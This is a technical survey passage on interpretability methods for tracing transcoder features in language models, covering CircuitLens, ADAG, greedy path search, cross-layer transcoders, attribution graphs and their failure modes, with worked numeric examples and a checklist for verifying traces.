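For example, feature 619 in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B activates on words with no obvious common theme. The tokens that contributed through attention revealed a pattern that a list of those words would not have shown. The text had either already mentioned the thing the word referred to or marked it with a word like "the", "this", "former" or "latter".

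To test whether this helps in general, Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared CircuitLens with MaxAct\*, a method that shows a language model the strongest examples without tracing. Both methods used the strongest activations from the same 2.3 billion tokens. Clarity, measured as in the WeightLens tests, averaged 0.60 for CircuitLens and 0.43 for MaxAct\* across the ten layers in their results. Average purity was almost the same, at 0.64 and 0.62.

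With only 24 million tokens and samples from the whole range of activations, CircuitLens scored about 0.40 on clarity and 0.44 on purity. Because the dataset and the sampling changed together, these scores don't show whether sampling the whole range helps. Clarity rose only from 0.17 to 0.27 in layer 12, where improvement would be most useful because Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe most of its features as extremely dependent on context.

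The grouping has its own problems. One feature responds to colour words, mostly for clothing. The usual settings split its examples into white clothes and green or black containers, and left out white flowers, a grey mouse and a blue frock. The authors thought a single group described the feature more clearly.

Storing the activations took a one-off five hours on one A100 graphics processor. Processing 1,000 features then took about eight hours, or just under half a minute per feature. At this rate, processing all of the roughly 426,000 features in the 26 Gemma transcoders would take about 3,400 hours, not counting the time the language model needs to write the descriptions.

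A more basic limitation is that CircuitLens traces back through only one head and then highlights the token at the position that head reads. In "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", if the head read position 35, CircuitLens would highlight the comma there, even though the useful information at that position was about the surname.

### Attribution all the way back to the tokens

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, avoid stopping at an intermediate position by computing a gradient back to the token embeddings. For a neuron with activation $m$, the score of the token at position $i$ is

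$$x^{(i)} \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x^{(i)}}$$

where $x^{(i)}$ is the token's embedding. They treat attention weights and other nonlinear parts of the model as constants. The result is a score for every token up to the neuron's position, though like any ordinary gradient it adds up all the routes.

They used these scores to test what they call *locality bias*, the assumption that the token where a feature activates is enough to describe it. They chose 128 random MLP neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found the texts that activated each one most strongly in the positive and negative directions. The eight preceding tokens explained the neurons well only in the first three layers. In later layers, more and more of the attribution went to tokens further back. The test used neurons rather than transcoder features, but the result is a good reason not to limit a trace to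 the last few words.

ADAG also has a language model describe the highlighted tokens and a second model predict the scores from the description. It rates each description by the correlation between the predicted and actual scores. Arora and colleagues tested this on eight hand-made groups of neurons that help name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The automatic descriptions averaged 0.774, and those by a human expert averaged 0.779.

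The averages hide large differences between groups. The automatic description scored higher than the human one for the "Dallas" group (0.941 versus 0.784) but lower for the "say Austin" group (0.437 versus 0.665). The comparison also favored the language model by using the best of its 20 attempts. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) points out that language models both write and score ADAG's labels. A high score shows that a description is useful to another model, which is weaker evidence than checking whether the highlighted words activate the neurons.

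Treating attention weights as constants also affects which tokens a method can highlight. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) also treats them as constants, because this gave more plausible results. It illustrates the drawback with an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token after it. On a text of the form "A B ... A", the method highlights only the copied token, "B". It highlights neither occurrence of "A", although the head would not have found "B" without them.

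## How the path search misses part of the computation

Dunefsky and colleagues counted their blind case study of feature 235, the "caught" feature, as mostly a success, but the trace left out something important.

Dunefsky and colleagues traced feature 235 on three prompts, and each time nearly all the attribution came from the final token. On the first prompt, the largest contributor was tc7[14382], whose strongest layer-0 connections were to features for "caught", "captured" and "catch". The other two prompts led to tc7[14382] again and to tc0[1636], a feature for "caught". The researchers guessed that feature 235 activates on past-tense synonyms of "to catch".

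The top examples contained only forms of "caught", without any synonyms. They also had something in common that the traces hadn't suggested. In all of them "caught" was a participle, as in "was caught", and never the main verb, as in "he caught the ball". To explore this, the team compared two short prompts, first in the original model and then with all the earlier MLP layers replaced by transcoders:

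| Prompt | Original model | With transcoders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "He was caught" | 19.97 | 16.45 |
| "He caught the ball" | 0.81 | 9.00 |
| Difference | 19.16 | 7.45 |

GPT2-small processes text from left to right, so "the ball" can't affect the feature's activation at "caught". Up to "caught", the prompts differ only in the word "was", which also moves "caught" one position later. Unless that shift matters a lot, "was" accounts for nearly all of the feature's activation on the first prompt. But the traces suggested that the feature depended almost entirely on its own token.

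The feature's label on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features, is just "instances of the word 'caught'", so it doesn't capture the same distinction either. The tokens the feature promotes most are a better clue. They include "cheating", "asleep", "between" and "red" (perhaps for "red-handed"), which can all follow "was caught", although "umber" and "Archdemon" are on the list too.

### The search or the transcoders?

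The team has explained this case in two ways. In the paper, they conclude that the transcoders didn't model this nuance accurately. In notes on their code, they say the case study includes a situation where the greedy search fails to capture all of the model's computation. The numbers somewhat support both explanations.

The transcoders preserve only 39% of the difference between the prompts. About 70% of the loss comes from "He caught the ball". The original model keeps the feature almost off on this prompt, but the transcoders reproduce little of that suppression, so the feature is much too active.

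A difference of 7.45 remains even with transcoders, though, so they carry some of the information about "was". When the team looked specifically for paths through "was" in "He was caught", they found that head 0 of layer 1 was important. It read from position 2, which is "was" if a start-of-text marker occupies position 0. They found mild attributions to features for "was" and related words through this head. The paper doesn't give the sizes of these attributions, so we can't tell how much of the difference passes through the head.

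The choice of prompts probably made the problem worse. The first prompt was one of 13, out of 12,800, where the feature's activation exceeded 11. At 128 tokens each, the 12,800 prompts contained about 1.6 million tokens. According to Neuronpedia, the feature is active on 0.022% of tokens, which would be about 360 in this set, so the 13 prompts represent only the top few percent of its activations. If "caught" is a participle in all 13, comparing their traces can't show what happens when it isn't one.

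A contribution from the final position also doesn't necessarily come from the final token. Eight attention layers come before tc7[14382], and any of them could have brought information about "was" into that position.

Several distinct problems can produce a trace like this one, and each needs a different test. (Freezing the attention weights is a further cause, which a later section covers.)

### Cuts based on net attribution

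Suppose a target has three inputs with attributions of 5, 4 and 0.5, and the search keeps two paths per round. It drops the third input in the first round and never traces that input's sources. But this input might be a feature that one token increases and another decreases, with the two tokens contributing +6 and −5.5 to the target through it. The token that contributes +6 could then have more influence than any other in the prompt, and it would be missing from the output.

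This can happen because a small net attribution puts no limit on the size of its parts. Raising $N$ helps, but it can produce a misleading picture along the way. Suppose that the input of 5 consists of contributions of 3 and 2 from two tokens, and that the input of 4 comes from a single token. There are no biases, so the true total is 9.5. The second round then gives:

| Setting | Kept in round 2 | Total |
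| --- | --- | --- |
| $N = 2$, signed ranking | 4, 3 | 7 |
| $N = 3$, signed ranking | 6, 4, 3 | 13 |
| $N = 3$, ranking by absolute value | 6, −5.5, 4 | 4.5 |
| $N = 5$, either ranking | 6, −5.5, 4, 3, 2 | 9.5 |

With $N = 3$ and signed ranking, the search finds the most influential token but misses the one that nearly cancels it, so the total is too high. Ranking by absolute value finds both but drops two ordinary contributions.

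A gradient can reveal this kind of cut. With the attention weights and LayerNorm scales frozen as before, one backward pass gives every token embedding a score that includes the routes the search dropped. If a token has a large score but no path in the search's output, the search must have cut its paths. In the example, this check would flag the tokens behind both the +6 and the −5.5.

The gradient can also miss a token's influence, because it adds up routes with opposite signs. If the +6 and the −5.5 came from the same token by two routes, that token's score would be only 0.5. To catch this, one can trace each dropped candidate back one more step and add up the absolute values of its inputs, which here gives 11.5, compared with a net attribution of 0.5. For a layer-8 feature at position 37, which has about 4,425 candidates in the first step, this check takes fewer than 20 million attributions.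 That is far more than the search needs, but still not much work for a graphics processor.

### Many small contributions

Even without any cancellation, a ranking can hide an influence spread thinly over many components. A layer-8 feature at position 37 can receive input from 4,104 combinations of head and position, and 3,996 of these read an earlier position. If each of those 3,996 contributed 0.005, the earlier text would contribute about 20 in total, as much as the whole activation of feature 235 on "He was caught". But probably none of them would appear in a list of the top 20 paths.

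This seems plausible for a feature that responds to a general kind of passage, as tc8[479] does. Many words in the passage might each add a little to the activation, and no single path would be essential.

The remedy is to sum attributions before ranking them. Attributions in the same round are additive, so summing the scores of all heads that read position 31 gives that position's total, and summing one head's scores over all positions gives that head's total. This takes almost no extra computation because the search already calculates these scores in its first round, before it discards most of them.

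It is best to keep positive and negative totals separate. Otherwise, a position with contributions of +3 and −3 would total zero and look as irrelevant as a position with no contributions.

We can also group similar features and add up their contributions. If five features for years each contribute 0.4, the concept of a year contributes 2 in total, even though none of the five may make the list. This grouping should come after grouping by position because it depends on someone's judgement about what the features mean, while grouping by position does not.

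### Suppression

Because the search ranks candidates by signed attribution, it tends to leave out inhibitors. Some positive influences disappear with them.

Suppose an inhibitor has an activation of 3 and each unit of its activation lowers the target by 1, so its attribution is −3. Its activation is the sum of +5 from "caught" and −2 from "was". "Was" therefore raises the target by 2 by reducing the inhibitor's activation. This might be among the largest positive contributions from context, but the search can reach it only through the inhibitor, which it has dropped.

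On "He caught the ball", the token "caught" probably still makes large positive contributions to feature 235, because the token itself hasn't changed. A signed search might therefore return much the same list as it does for "He was caught", even though the activation is only 0.81. If the positive contributions added up to 20, the negative ones, including the bias, would have to add up to about −19. The analyst could subtract the activation from the positive total to learn how much suppression to look for.

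On most prompts the mismatch will be smaller and easier to overlook. Ranking paths by absolute value, or reserving some places for negative paths, avoids relying on someone noticing it. Either change has to apply in every round of the search, because an inhibitor can also act on a feature in the middle of a path.

### Features that are inactive on the prompt

In the last example, "was" only weakened the inhibitor. If it had switched the inhibitor off completely, the inhibitor's attribution would be zero and no path could pass through it.

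In a made-up mechanism of this kind, the inhibitor receives +4 from "caught" and −6 from "was", and each unit of its activation lowers the target by 4.5. The target also receives 20 directly from "caught".

| | "He was caught" | "He caught" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct contribution from "caught" | 20 | 20 |
| Inhibitor's input | 4 − 6 = −2 | 4 |
| Inhibitor's activation | 0 | 4 |
| Inhibitor's contribution | 0 | −18 |
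| Target's activation | 20 | 2 |

On "He was caught", the trace attributes the target feature's entire activation of 20 to "caught". The contributions add up exactly, the search has pruned no paths, and the transcoders have no error. But removing "was" would reduce the activation to 2.

This pattern resembles the numbers for feature 235, but nobody has shown that the feature works this way. A feature with a threshold could produce a similar result. If it receives 5 from "caught" and 3 from "was" and has a bias of −6, its activation is 2 when both words are present and 0 when either is missing. A trace gives "caught" the higher score, although both words are equally necessary.

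In both cases, the trace correctly accounts for the activation on one prompt. The mistake is to read it as an explanation of why the activation is high on this prompt and low on another. To answer that, one has to trace both prompts and subtract. With $A$ and $B$ for the two prompts, the difference in the target's activation is

$$z'_A - z'_B = \sum_i (d_i \cdot e')\left(z_i^A - z_i^B\right) + \Delta_{\text{heads}} + \Delta_{\text{embedding}} + \Delta_{\text{error}}$$

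The sum runs over the transcoder features in lower layers at the target's position, and the other terms are the differences in what the heads, the embedding and the transcoder errors contribute. The target's bias and the other constants cancel. For simplicity, the formula leaves out the LayerNorm scale. In practice, each activation has to be multiplied by the scale from its own prompt, so the constants that pass through LayerNorm no longer cancel exactly.

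In the example, the direct contributions from "caught" cancel, and the inhibitor's score is $(-4.5) \times (0 - 4) = +18$. The inhibitor, which did not show up before, is now the whole explanation. The next step would be to trace it on "He caught", where it is active, and compare its input there with its input on "He was caught".

The formula requires the target to be active on both prompts. Feature 235 is, though only barely on "He caught the ball". If the target is off on one prompt, the left-hand side should use the values before the ReLU. If the prompts have different lengths, it is easier to compare each head's whole output than to match up source positions.

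An analyst can also use the weights to find candidates when there is no second prompt. The features with the most negative entries in the target's pullback would suppress the target most if they fired, and the analyst could look for texts where they do. Interference would put many irrelevant features among them, so they are only a starting point.

### Transcoder error

The team that trained the GPT2-small transcoders found that replacing all 12 MLP layers with them raised the model's next-token prediction loss from 3.59 to 4.23 nats. This 0.64-nat increase means the typical probability of the correct next token falls to a little over half of what it was. Keeping the original MLPs in layers 0 and 11 lowered the loss to 4.06 nats, so those two layers account for about a quarter of the increase.

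Layer 0 can affect a feature in layer 8, though layer 11 can't. The layer-0 transcoder had a higher reconstruction error than most of the others, which is a problem because analysts mostly rely on layer-0 features to identify tokens.

The loss is a crude measure of errors in a trace, because it averages over many tokens and over everything the model predicts, while a trace depends on one direction on one prompt. A transcoder could also miss much of what a layer does without raising the loss much. For layer 8, even replacing the MLP's output with its average over the dataset didn't make the loss much worse. The team suspects this is because GPT2-small was trained with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so other parts can compensate for a missing layer.

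A test on the citation feature, tc8[355], gives a more direct view. Because the traces had never turned up a comma feature, Dunefsky and colleagues compared a citation with and without the comma before the year:

| Prompt | Original model | With transcoders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "(Leisman, 1976;" | 12.48 | 4.86 |
| "(Leisman 1976;" | 12.13 | 4.91 |

The comma makes almost no difference in either version, so the traces correctly gave it little weight. But the transcoders lose about 60% of the activation on both prompts.

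There was hardly any contrast to preserve here, since the difference between the prompts is only 0.35 in the original model. With transcoders, it is −0.05. For "caught", the transcoders kept 82% of the activation on "He was caught" but lost most of a large contrast with "He caught the ball". Checking one prompt therefore isn't enough to show that the transcoders capture what a feature distinguishes.

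When transcoders replace all the earlier MLPs, their errors compound because each transcoder receives a stream that the previous ones have already distorted. The distorted streams can also change the attention weights. The path search avoids both problems by using activations stored from a run of the original model, so it would also be wrong to conclude that 60% of a trace of the citation feature is error.

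For example, suppose the layer-0 MLP contributes 10 to the input of a layer-1 feature with a bias of −5, so the feature's activation is 5. Each unit of activation adds 2 to the target, so the feature contributes 10. Now suppose the layer-0 transcoder reproduces only 8 of the MLP's contribution of 10. With the transcoder in place, the layer-1 feature's activation is $8 - 5 = 3$ and it contributes 6 to the target, so a 20% error in layer 0 causes a 40% error at the target.

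The path search would still use the stored activation of 5 and give the layer-1 feature its correct attribution of 10. The error appears only when the trace goes one step further back, where the layer-0 features contribute 16, the bias contributes −10, and transcoder error makes up the remaining 4. The error remains, but it is now a separate term whose size and layer are known.

To measure it on a real prompt, one takes the vector $v'$ at the current end of the path and calculates

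$$v' \cdot \left(\text{MLP}^{(l)}(x) - TC^{(l)}(x)\right)$$

for each lower MLP layer, using the stored inputs and outputs. If one of these numbers is as large as the attributions of the leading features, the list of paths is missing something that no value of $N$ will recover. The calculation has to be repeated at each step back, since an error that hardly affects the target directly might matter a lot to a feature further down the path. An attribution graph with error nodes keeps these terms in view throughout.

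For a contrast between prompts, it also helps to find the layer responsible. For "He caught the ball", one could start with all the earlier transcoders in place, which gives an activation of 9.00, and restore the original MLPs one at a time. If restoring one layer's MLP brought the activation most of the way down to 0.81, that layer's transcoder would be the place to look for the missing computation. The drop might instead be spread over several layers, which would rule out a simple repair.

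### A procedure for checking a trace

The following checks cover the problems above, roughly in order of effort:

1. **Sum everything.** Add up the first-round attributions of all candidates, kept or not, along with the biases and transcoder errors. The total should equal the target's activation. If it doesn't, there is a mistake in the code.
2. **Sum what was kept.** Add up the paths kept in the first round and compare the total with the activation minus the target's bias. Then list what was left out under separate headings: positive contributions, negative contributions and transcoder error. Do the same at any later step that matters to the conclusion.
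3. **Group by position.** Compare the feature's own position with each earlier position, using all candidates and not just the ones that were kept.
4. **Vary the search.** Repeat it with several values of $N$, for example 10, 20, 40 and 80, and rank by absolute value as well as by signed attribution. Tokens that appear only in some of the runs need a closer look.
5. **Run minimal pairs.** Change one word in the prompt and measure the target's activation in the original model. Where it changes a lot, trace both versions and subtract.
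6. **Repeat the pairs with transcoders.** If the contrast shrinks, part of the explanation lies in what the transcoders miss.

There is no published threshold for how much of the activation the kept paths should explain, and the amount needed depends on the claim. Paths that cover 60% of the activation might be enough to show that a feature responds to semicolons, but they can't show that it responds to nothing else.

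The choice of pairs in step 5 also matters. "He was caught" and "He caught the ball" differ in both grammar and the position of "caught". Comparing "He was caught" with "He then caught" would keep the position the same. In "He had caught", "caught" is still a participle but the sentence is active, so it would test whether the feature responds to participles in general or only to the passive. "He got caught" would show whether "was" is necessary.

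Minimal pairs can be run without the path search, so it makes sense to try a few before tracing. For feature 235, comparing two short prompts revealed a dependence on context that tracing three long prompts had missed. Choosing useful pairs requires some idea of what to vary. Here that idea came from reading the top examples, which the rules of the blind studies had forbidden until the end.

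## Computing the whole graph instead of a few paths

Many of the checks in the last section add up contributions that the greedy search calculates and then throws away. Ameisen and colleagues keep these contributions by starting with an attribution graph that contains every active feature on a prompt and every direct link between two features. They discard parts of the graph only after calculating how much each part contributes to the output over all its routes. The score for a single link is essentially the one from Dunefsky and colleagues, but the transcoders, the treatment of errors and the ranking are different.

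### Features that write to many layers

An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP layer, so a trace often runs through a chain of near-identical features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from ordinary transcoders had a path of length seven that contained only Copenhagen features, as successive layers amplified the same information.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can represent such a chain as a single feature. Each CLT feature reads the stream at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for that layer's MLP output and for every later one. If $z^{(k)}$ is the list of feature activations in layer $k$, the CLT's imitation of the MLP output in layer $l$ is

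$$\hat{y}^{(l)} = \sum_{k \le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{(k \to l)}\, z^{(k)}$$

Training covers all layers at once, minimising the squared error summed over layers plus a penalty for each active feature. The penalty grows with the feature's activation and with the norm of its concatenated decoder vectors.

With a CLT, the Copenhagen chain shrank to features in layer 1. On an analogy prompt about capital cities, paths from the tokens to the output averaged 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with ordinary transcoders. A CLT has many more decoder weights than a set of ordinary transcoders with the same number of features, but the rest of the method works with either.

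### Making the stand-in exact on one prompt

Replacing all the MLP layers with the CLT produces a *replacement model*. Ameisen and colleagues tested one for their 18-layer model, using a CLT with 10 million features. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident. Still, a model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining what the original did on a particular prompt.

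They therefore build a *local* replacement model for each prompt. It uses the attention weights and normalisation scales from a run of the original model. At every layer and position, it also adds the difference between the MLP's true output and the CLT's. With these corrections, all activations and output scores match the original exactly. They would match even if the CLT were useless, because the corrections make up for any error, so the match is no evidence that the CLT computes things the way the model does.

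Each correction becomes an *error node* in the graph. The idea comes from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024), which splits a model's internal vectors into SAE features and a leftover error, and keeps the error as part of the computation. In its tests on prompts where a model has to choose between verb forms such as "has" and "have", removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely damaged performance, while removing those for MLP and attention outputs did less harm.

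An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones. A trace that reaches one has to stop, as it does at a token embedding, but without identifying an input token as the source.

### One edge for every direct link

The finished graph has four kinds of node: token embeddings, active features, error nodes and outputs. Let $z_s$ be the activation of an earlier feature $s$, in layer $l_s$, and let $d_s^{(l)}$ be its decoder vector for layer $l$. The edge from $s$ to a later feature $t$, in layer $l_t$, is

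$$E_{s \to t} = z_s \sum_{l = l_s}^{l_t - 1} d_s^{(l)} \cdot v_t^{(l)}$$

where $v_t^{(l)}$ is the pullback of $t$'s encoder vector to the stream at $s$'s position, just after layer $l$. This pullback adds up every route through the frozen attention heads and the residual stream, but leaves out routes that go through another feature. A single backward pass from $t$ gives all the edges into it. Apart from constant biases, these edges add up to $t$'s input before its activation function.

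Attention heads are no longer nodes, because the edges absorb them. On the "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)" prompt, the year feature at position 36 would have one edge to the citation feature at position 37. This edge would combine head 6 of layer 5 with every other head, or chain of heads, that carries the year forward. Combining them picks up influence that is spread thinly over many heads, but it hides which head did the carrying, and contributions with opposite signs can cancel. (For one model, Qwen3-1.7B, Neuronpedia can now draw graphs with separate nodes for attention, using a method from the research group OpenMOSS.)

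### Adding up paths of every length

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the nodes that matter, Ameisen and colleagues calculate how strongly each one influences the output through all possible paths:

1. Replace every edge with its absolute value.
2. Divide the edges into each node by their total, so that they become shares that add up to 1. Put the shares in a matrix $M$, with a row for each target and a column for each source.
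3. Define the strength of a path as the product of the shares along it. The entries of $M$ are then the strengths of all one-step paths, those of $M^2$ are the combined strengths of all two-step paths, and so on.
4. Add up all the powers:

$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because the graph has no loops, and the matrix inverse gives the whole sum at once. A node's influence is its entry in the row for the output. If there are several output tokens, the node's influence is the average of its entries in their rows, weighted by each token's probability.

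A graph with four nodes is enough to show how this changes a ranking. Suppose a target T receives 4 from token Y, 3 from token X and 3 from a feature F, and that F gets all of its input from X. With the nodes in the order T, F, X, Y, the matrices are

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.3 & 0.3 & 0.4 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.3 & 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

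The strongest path comes from Y and has a strength of 0.4, so a greedy search with $N = 1$ would return only that path. X has two paths of strength 0.3, one direct and one through F, so its total influence is 0.6, which is more than Y's. Thirty paths of strength 0.02 would also total 0.6.

Suppose that F contributes −3 instead of 3. The influence scores don't change, because the method ignores signs. But X now adds 3 to T directly and subtracts 3 through F, so removing X would leave T unchanged, and an ordinary gradient would give X a score of zero. The influence score shows that X is heavily involved, but not whether it raises or lowers T. Determining that requires the signed edges.

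### Pruning

The method then sorts the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones that together account for about 80% of the total. It scores each remaining edge by multiplying the edge's share by the influence of the node it leads to, and keeps the edges that make up 98% of the total score. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500.

The cost depends on the threshold. *Completeness* measures how much of the input to the graph's important nodes comes from something other than errors, and here pruned nodes count as errors too. These are the figures for one prompt, where the model completes an acronym:

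| Influence threshold for nodes | Nodes left | Completeness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

For long prompts, computing the full graph takes too long. The alternative is to start from the outputs and repeatedly compute the inputs of the nodes that currently have the most influence, up to a fixed number of nodes. This method is also greedy, but it ranks nodes by their total influence rather than ranking single paths. Unexplored nodes count as errors, so we can still see how much the graph leaves out.

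### Which gaps this closes

The graph adds up small contributions before anything is cut, so a token with hundreds of weak routes to the output can still rank high. It also has nodes for whatever the transcoders miss, so the analyst doesn't have to calculate that separately. The ranking includes inhibitors and the tokens that weaken them. In the made-up example where "was" raised the target by partly suppressing an inhibitor, a greedy search would miss "was", but a graph would include it.

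If "was" had switched the inhibitor off completely, the inhibitor would also be missing from the graph, because inactive features don't get nodes. Ameisen and colleagues found a real case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. Explaining why the model answered a question can require explaining why the "can't answer" features were off. The researchers found these features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the unknown "Michael Batkin". They suggest a possible alternative to such pairs, which is to look for features that would become active if a single other feature were removed.

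Attention is still frozen, so the graph's edges also leave out a token's effect on where heads attend. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". The graph traces this to "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" but gives "National" very little influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" matters mainly by affecting where heads attend.

Pruning keeps nodes that influence the model's output, so if the feature being traced has little effect on the next token, it may disappear from the graph, together with everything that explains it.

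### How much the graphs account for

The *replacement score* is a stricter measure than completeness. It is the share of influence on the output that traces all the way back to tokens instead of ending at error nodes. In the four-node example it is 1. If half of F's input came from an error node, X's influence would drop to 0.45, the error node's influence would be 0.15, and the score would be 0.85.

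On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report these scores:

| Transcoders (10 million features) | Completeness | Replacement score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| One per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Even with the CLT, 39% of the influence comes from error nodes. The two kinds of transcoder have almost the same completeness, so the big difference in replacement score probably comes from path length. If about 80% of the input at each step is free of errors for the CLT, about $0.8^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ is left after 2.3 steps. For ordinary transcoders, the same calculation gives $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$. The path lengths come from a different prompt, so this is only a rough check, but both results are close to the actual scores. This suggests the CLT scores higher mainly because its shorter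 paths leave fewer places for errors to enter. The higher score is a real improvement only if the model itself takes so few steps.

On unusual text, the errors can make tracing impossible. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the refusal features could not be traced back to the words that had activated them.

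### Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps?

One group of researchers has argued that training rewards CLTs for leaving out intermediate steps. They built a two-layer model by hand to compute "(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)", where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Layer 0 computes the two XORs and layer 1 combines them. They trained a CLT and a pair of ordinary transcoders on all 16 possible inputs.

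The ordinary transcoders and the CLT both reproduced the model's outputs perfectly. The ordinary transcoder for layer 1 read the intermediate XOR results, as the model does. The CLT never used its layer-1 features. Instead, eight of its layer-0 features acted as a lookup table and wrote the answer directly into layer 1's output. A graph drawn from this CLT would have no link from the XORs to the answer, even though cutting that link breaks the model.

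The researchers blame the sparsity penalty. Once a feature is active, having it write to one more layer adds little to the penalty. Two decoder vectors of length 1 have a length of about 1.41 when concatenated, but if they belong to two separate features, their lengths add up to 2. With ten layers, the totals are about 3.2 and 10.

Their evidence from real language models is less direct. In a CLT for GPT2-small, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while ordinary transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contributions in the CLT graphs came from features in layers 0 and 1, but with ordinary transcoders the contributions were spread evenly over the layers.

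They also compared graphs for a passage of the MIT software licence that Gemma had memorised. The ordinary transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs, and these features also activated on other texts. The CLT graph had no equivalent features and looked like pure memorisation. Nobody knows which graph is right, and the researchers accept that the CLT might be correct here and that the intermediate steps might be artefacts of the ordinary transcoders.

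One skeptical reader pointed out that a single layer could compute the toy function, and asked whether the missing step mattered. Another cared about the missing step only if it led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and proposed testing the toy model on values other than true and false. The researchers replied that two different mechanisms can produce the same output for every input, and that a CLT is supposed to reveal which one the model uses.

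A third reader had already tried something close to the researchers' preferred fix, a penalty that sums the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors across layers. In CLTs for Qwen 3, it made little difference to how active features were distributed across layers. This is one informal report, but it casts some doubt on whether the choice of penalty is the main cause.

Ameisen and colleagues had already mentioned the risk. In the Copenhagen example, the graph from ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, while the CLT graph showed none of this. But CLTs and ordinary transcoders did about equally well in their perturbation tests.

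Skipped steps are less of a problem when a trace only needs to show which tokens mattered. In the toy model, the lookup-table features still read the right four inputs. Anyone who wants to know how those tokens had their effect should build the graph with both kinds of transcoder, and be suspicious of a CLT if most of its active features are in the first layer or two.

### A test on a known mechanism

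The greater-than task is a way to check CLTs on a real model, because earlier work had partly established how GPT2-small does it. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* trained a CLT with 589,824 features on GPT2-small. The CLT had about 79 active features per token and a token accuracy of 59%. The paper then drew a graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17".

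Features from the token "11" had dense connections to the final position, as one would hope. Several features at the final position promoted larger numbers, but not as neatly as the layer-10 features that Dunefsky and colleagues found. The feature that contributed most to "18" strongly promoted numbers above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. Another had an effect only when the starting year was 11, which looks more like a lookup table than a comparison. A third promoted even numbers after odd years and was also active in phrases like "pros and cons".

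Goodfire chose the features using a single prompt, and suggests that combining several prompts might remove some of the irrelevant features. The analysis covered only features at the final position, so it didn't test how well a graph traces influence from one position to another.

Judging by their index numbers, all nine features that Goodfire describes read from layers 7 to 9, although both earlier analyses pointed to layer 10. A CLT that represents late computations too early would produce this pattern. But the nine features were hand-picked, and none comes from the first two layers, where the Gemma graphs had nearly all their contributions.

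### Starting from a feature instead of an output

Hierarchical Attribution, an earlier method, can start from any feature and doesn't need a matrix inverse. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) described it in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. They used transcoders for the MLP layers of GPT2-small and SAEs for its embeddings and attention outputs, and froze the attention weights.

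The method makes one backward pass from the target and computes each node's attribution when the gradient reaches it. If the attribution is below a threshold, the gradient stops at that node, so the attributions of nodes further back count only paths through nodes that were kept. The usual approach deletes weak nodes after the backward pass is finished, so it can keep a node because of paths that run through deleted nodes.

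Ge and colleagues compared the two methods on 20 prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to". With the same number of nodes, Hierarchical Attribution consistently recovered more of the model's score for the right name than the other method did.

Unlike a greedy path search, this method doesn't limit the number of paths, and it sums small contributions that meet at the same node. The attributions of the graph's starting points add up to the part of the target's activation that the graph explains, assuming that no surviving feature would switch off after losing some of its inputs. But because the threshold applies to signed attributions, the method drops inhibitors and any node whose large positive and negative effects nearly cancel.

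For small graphs, Ge and colleagues inspected the contributions by hand. They traced a layer-1 feature that is active inside square brackets, using the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4". A layer-0 feature for the opening bracket contributed 104.1% of the activation at the "1" tokens, 102.6% at "2" and 314.2% at "3". On average, 83.8% of these contributions came through head 1 of layer 1. A feature for the closing bracket contributed negatively through the same head, which is why the opening bracket's percentage is so high at "3", just after the inner bracket closes.

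*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source library that computes, prunes and displays the newer graphs for models with up to 14 billion parameters. It supports cross-layer and ordinary transcoders and includes sets of transcoders for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. By default, it starts from the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if they cover 95% of the probability. Users can also start from a function of the output scores, such as the difference between two tokens' scores.

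Hanna and colleagues don't describe an option to start from a feature inside the model, but the graph contains what is needed. In the library's interface, clicking on a feature shows the nodes that contribute most to it. For a full ranking of the tokens behind a feature, one can do the following:

1. Cut the prompt off after the token where the feature is active. Later tokens can't affect it and only make the graph bigger.
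2. Compute the graph and use the matrix of edges from before pruning. If the run had a limit on the number of nodes, check that it included the feature's own inputs and those of the nodes behind it.
3. Turn the edges into shares and calculate $B$ as above, but read the row for the feature instead of the rows for the outputs.
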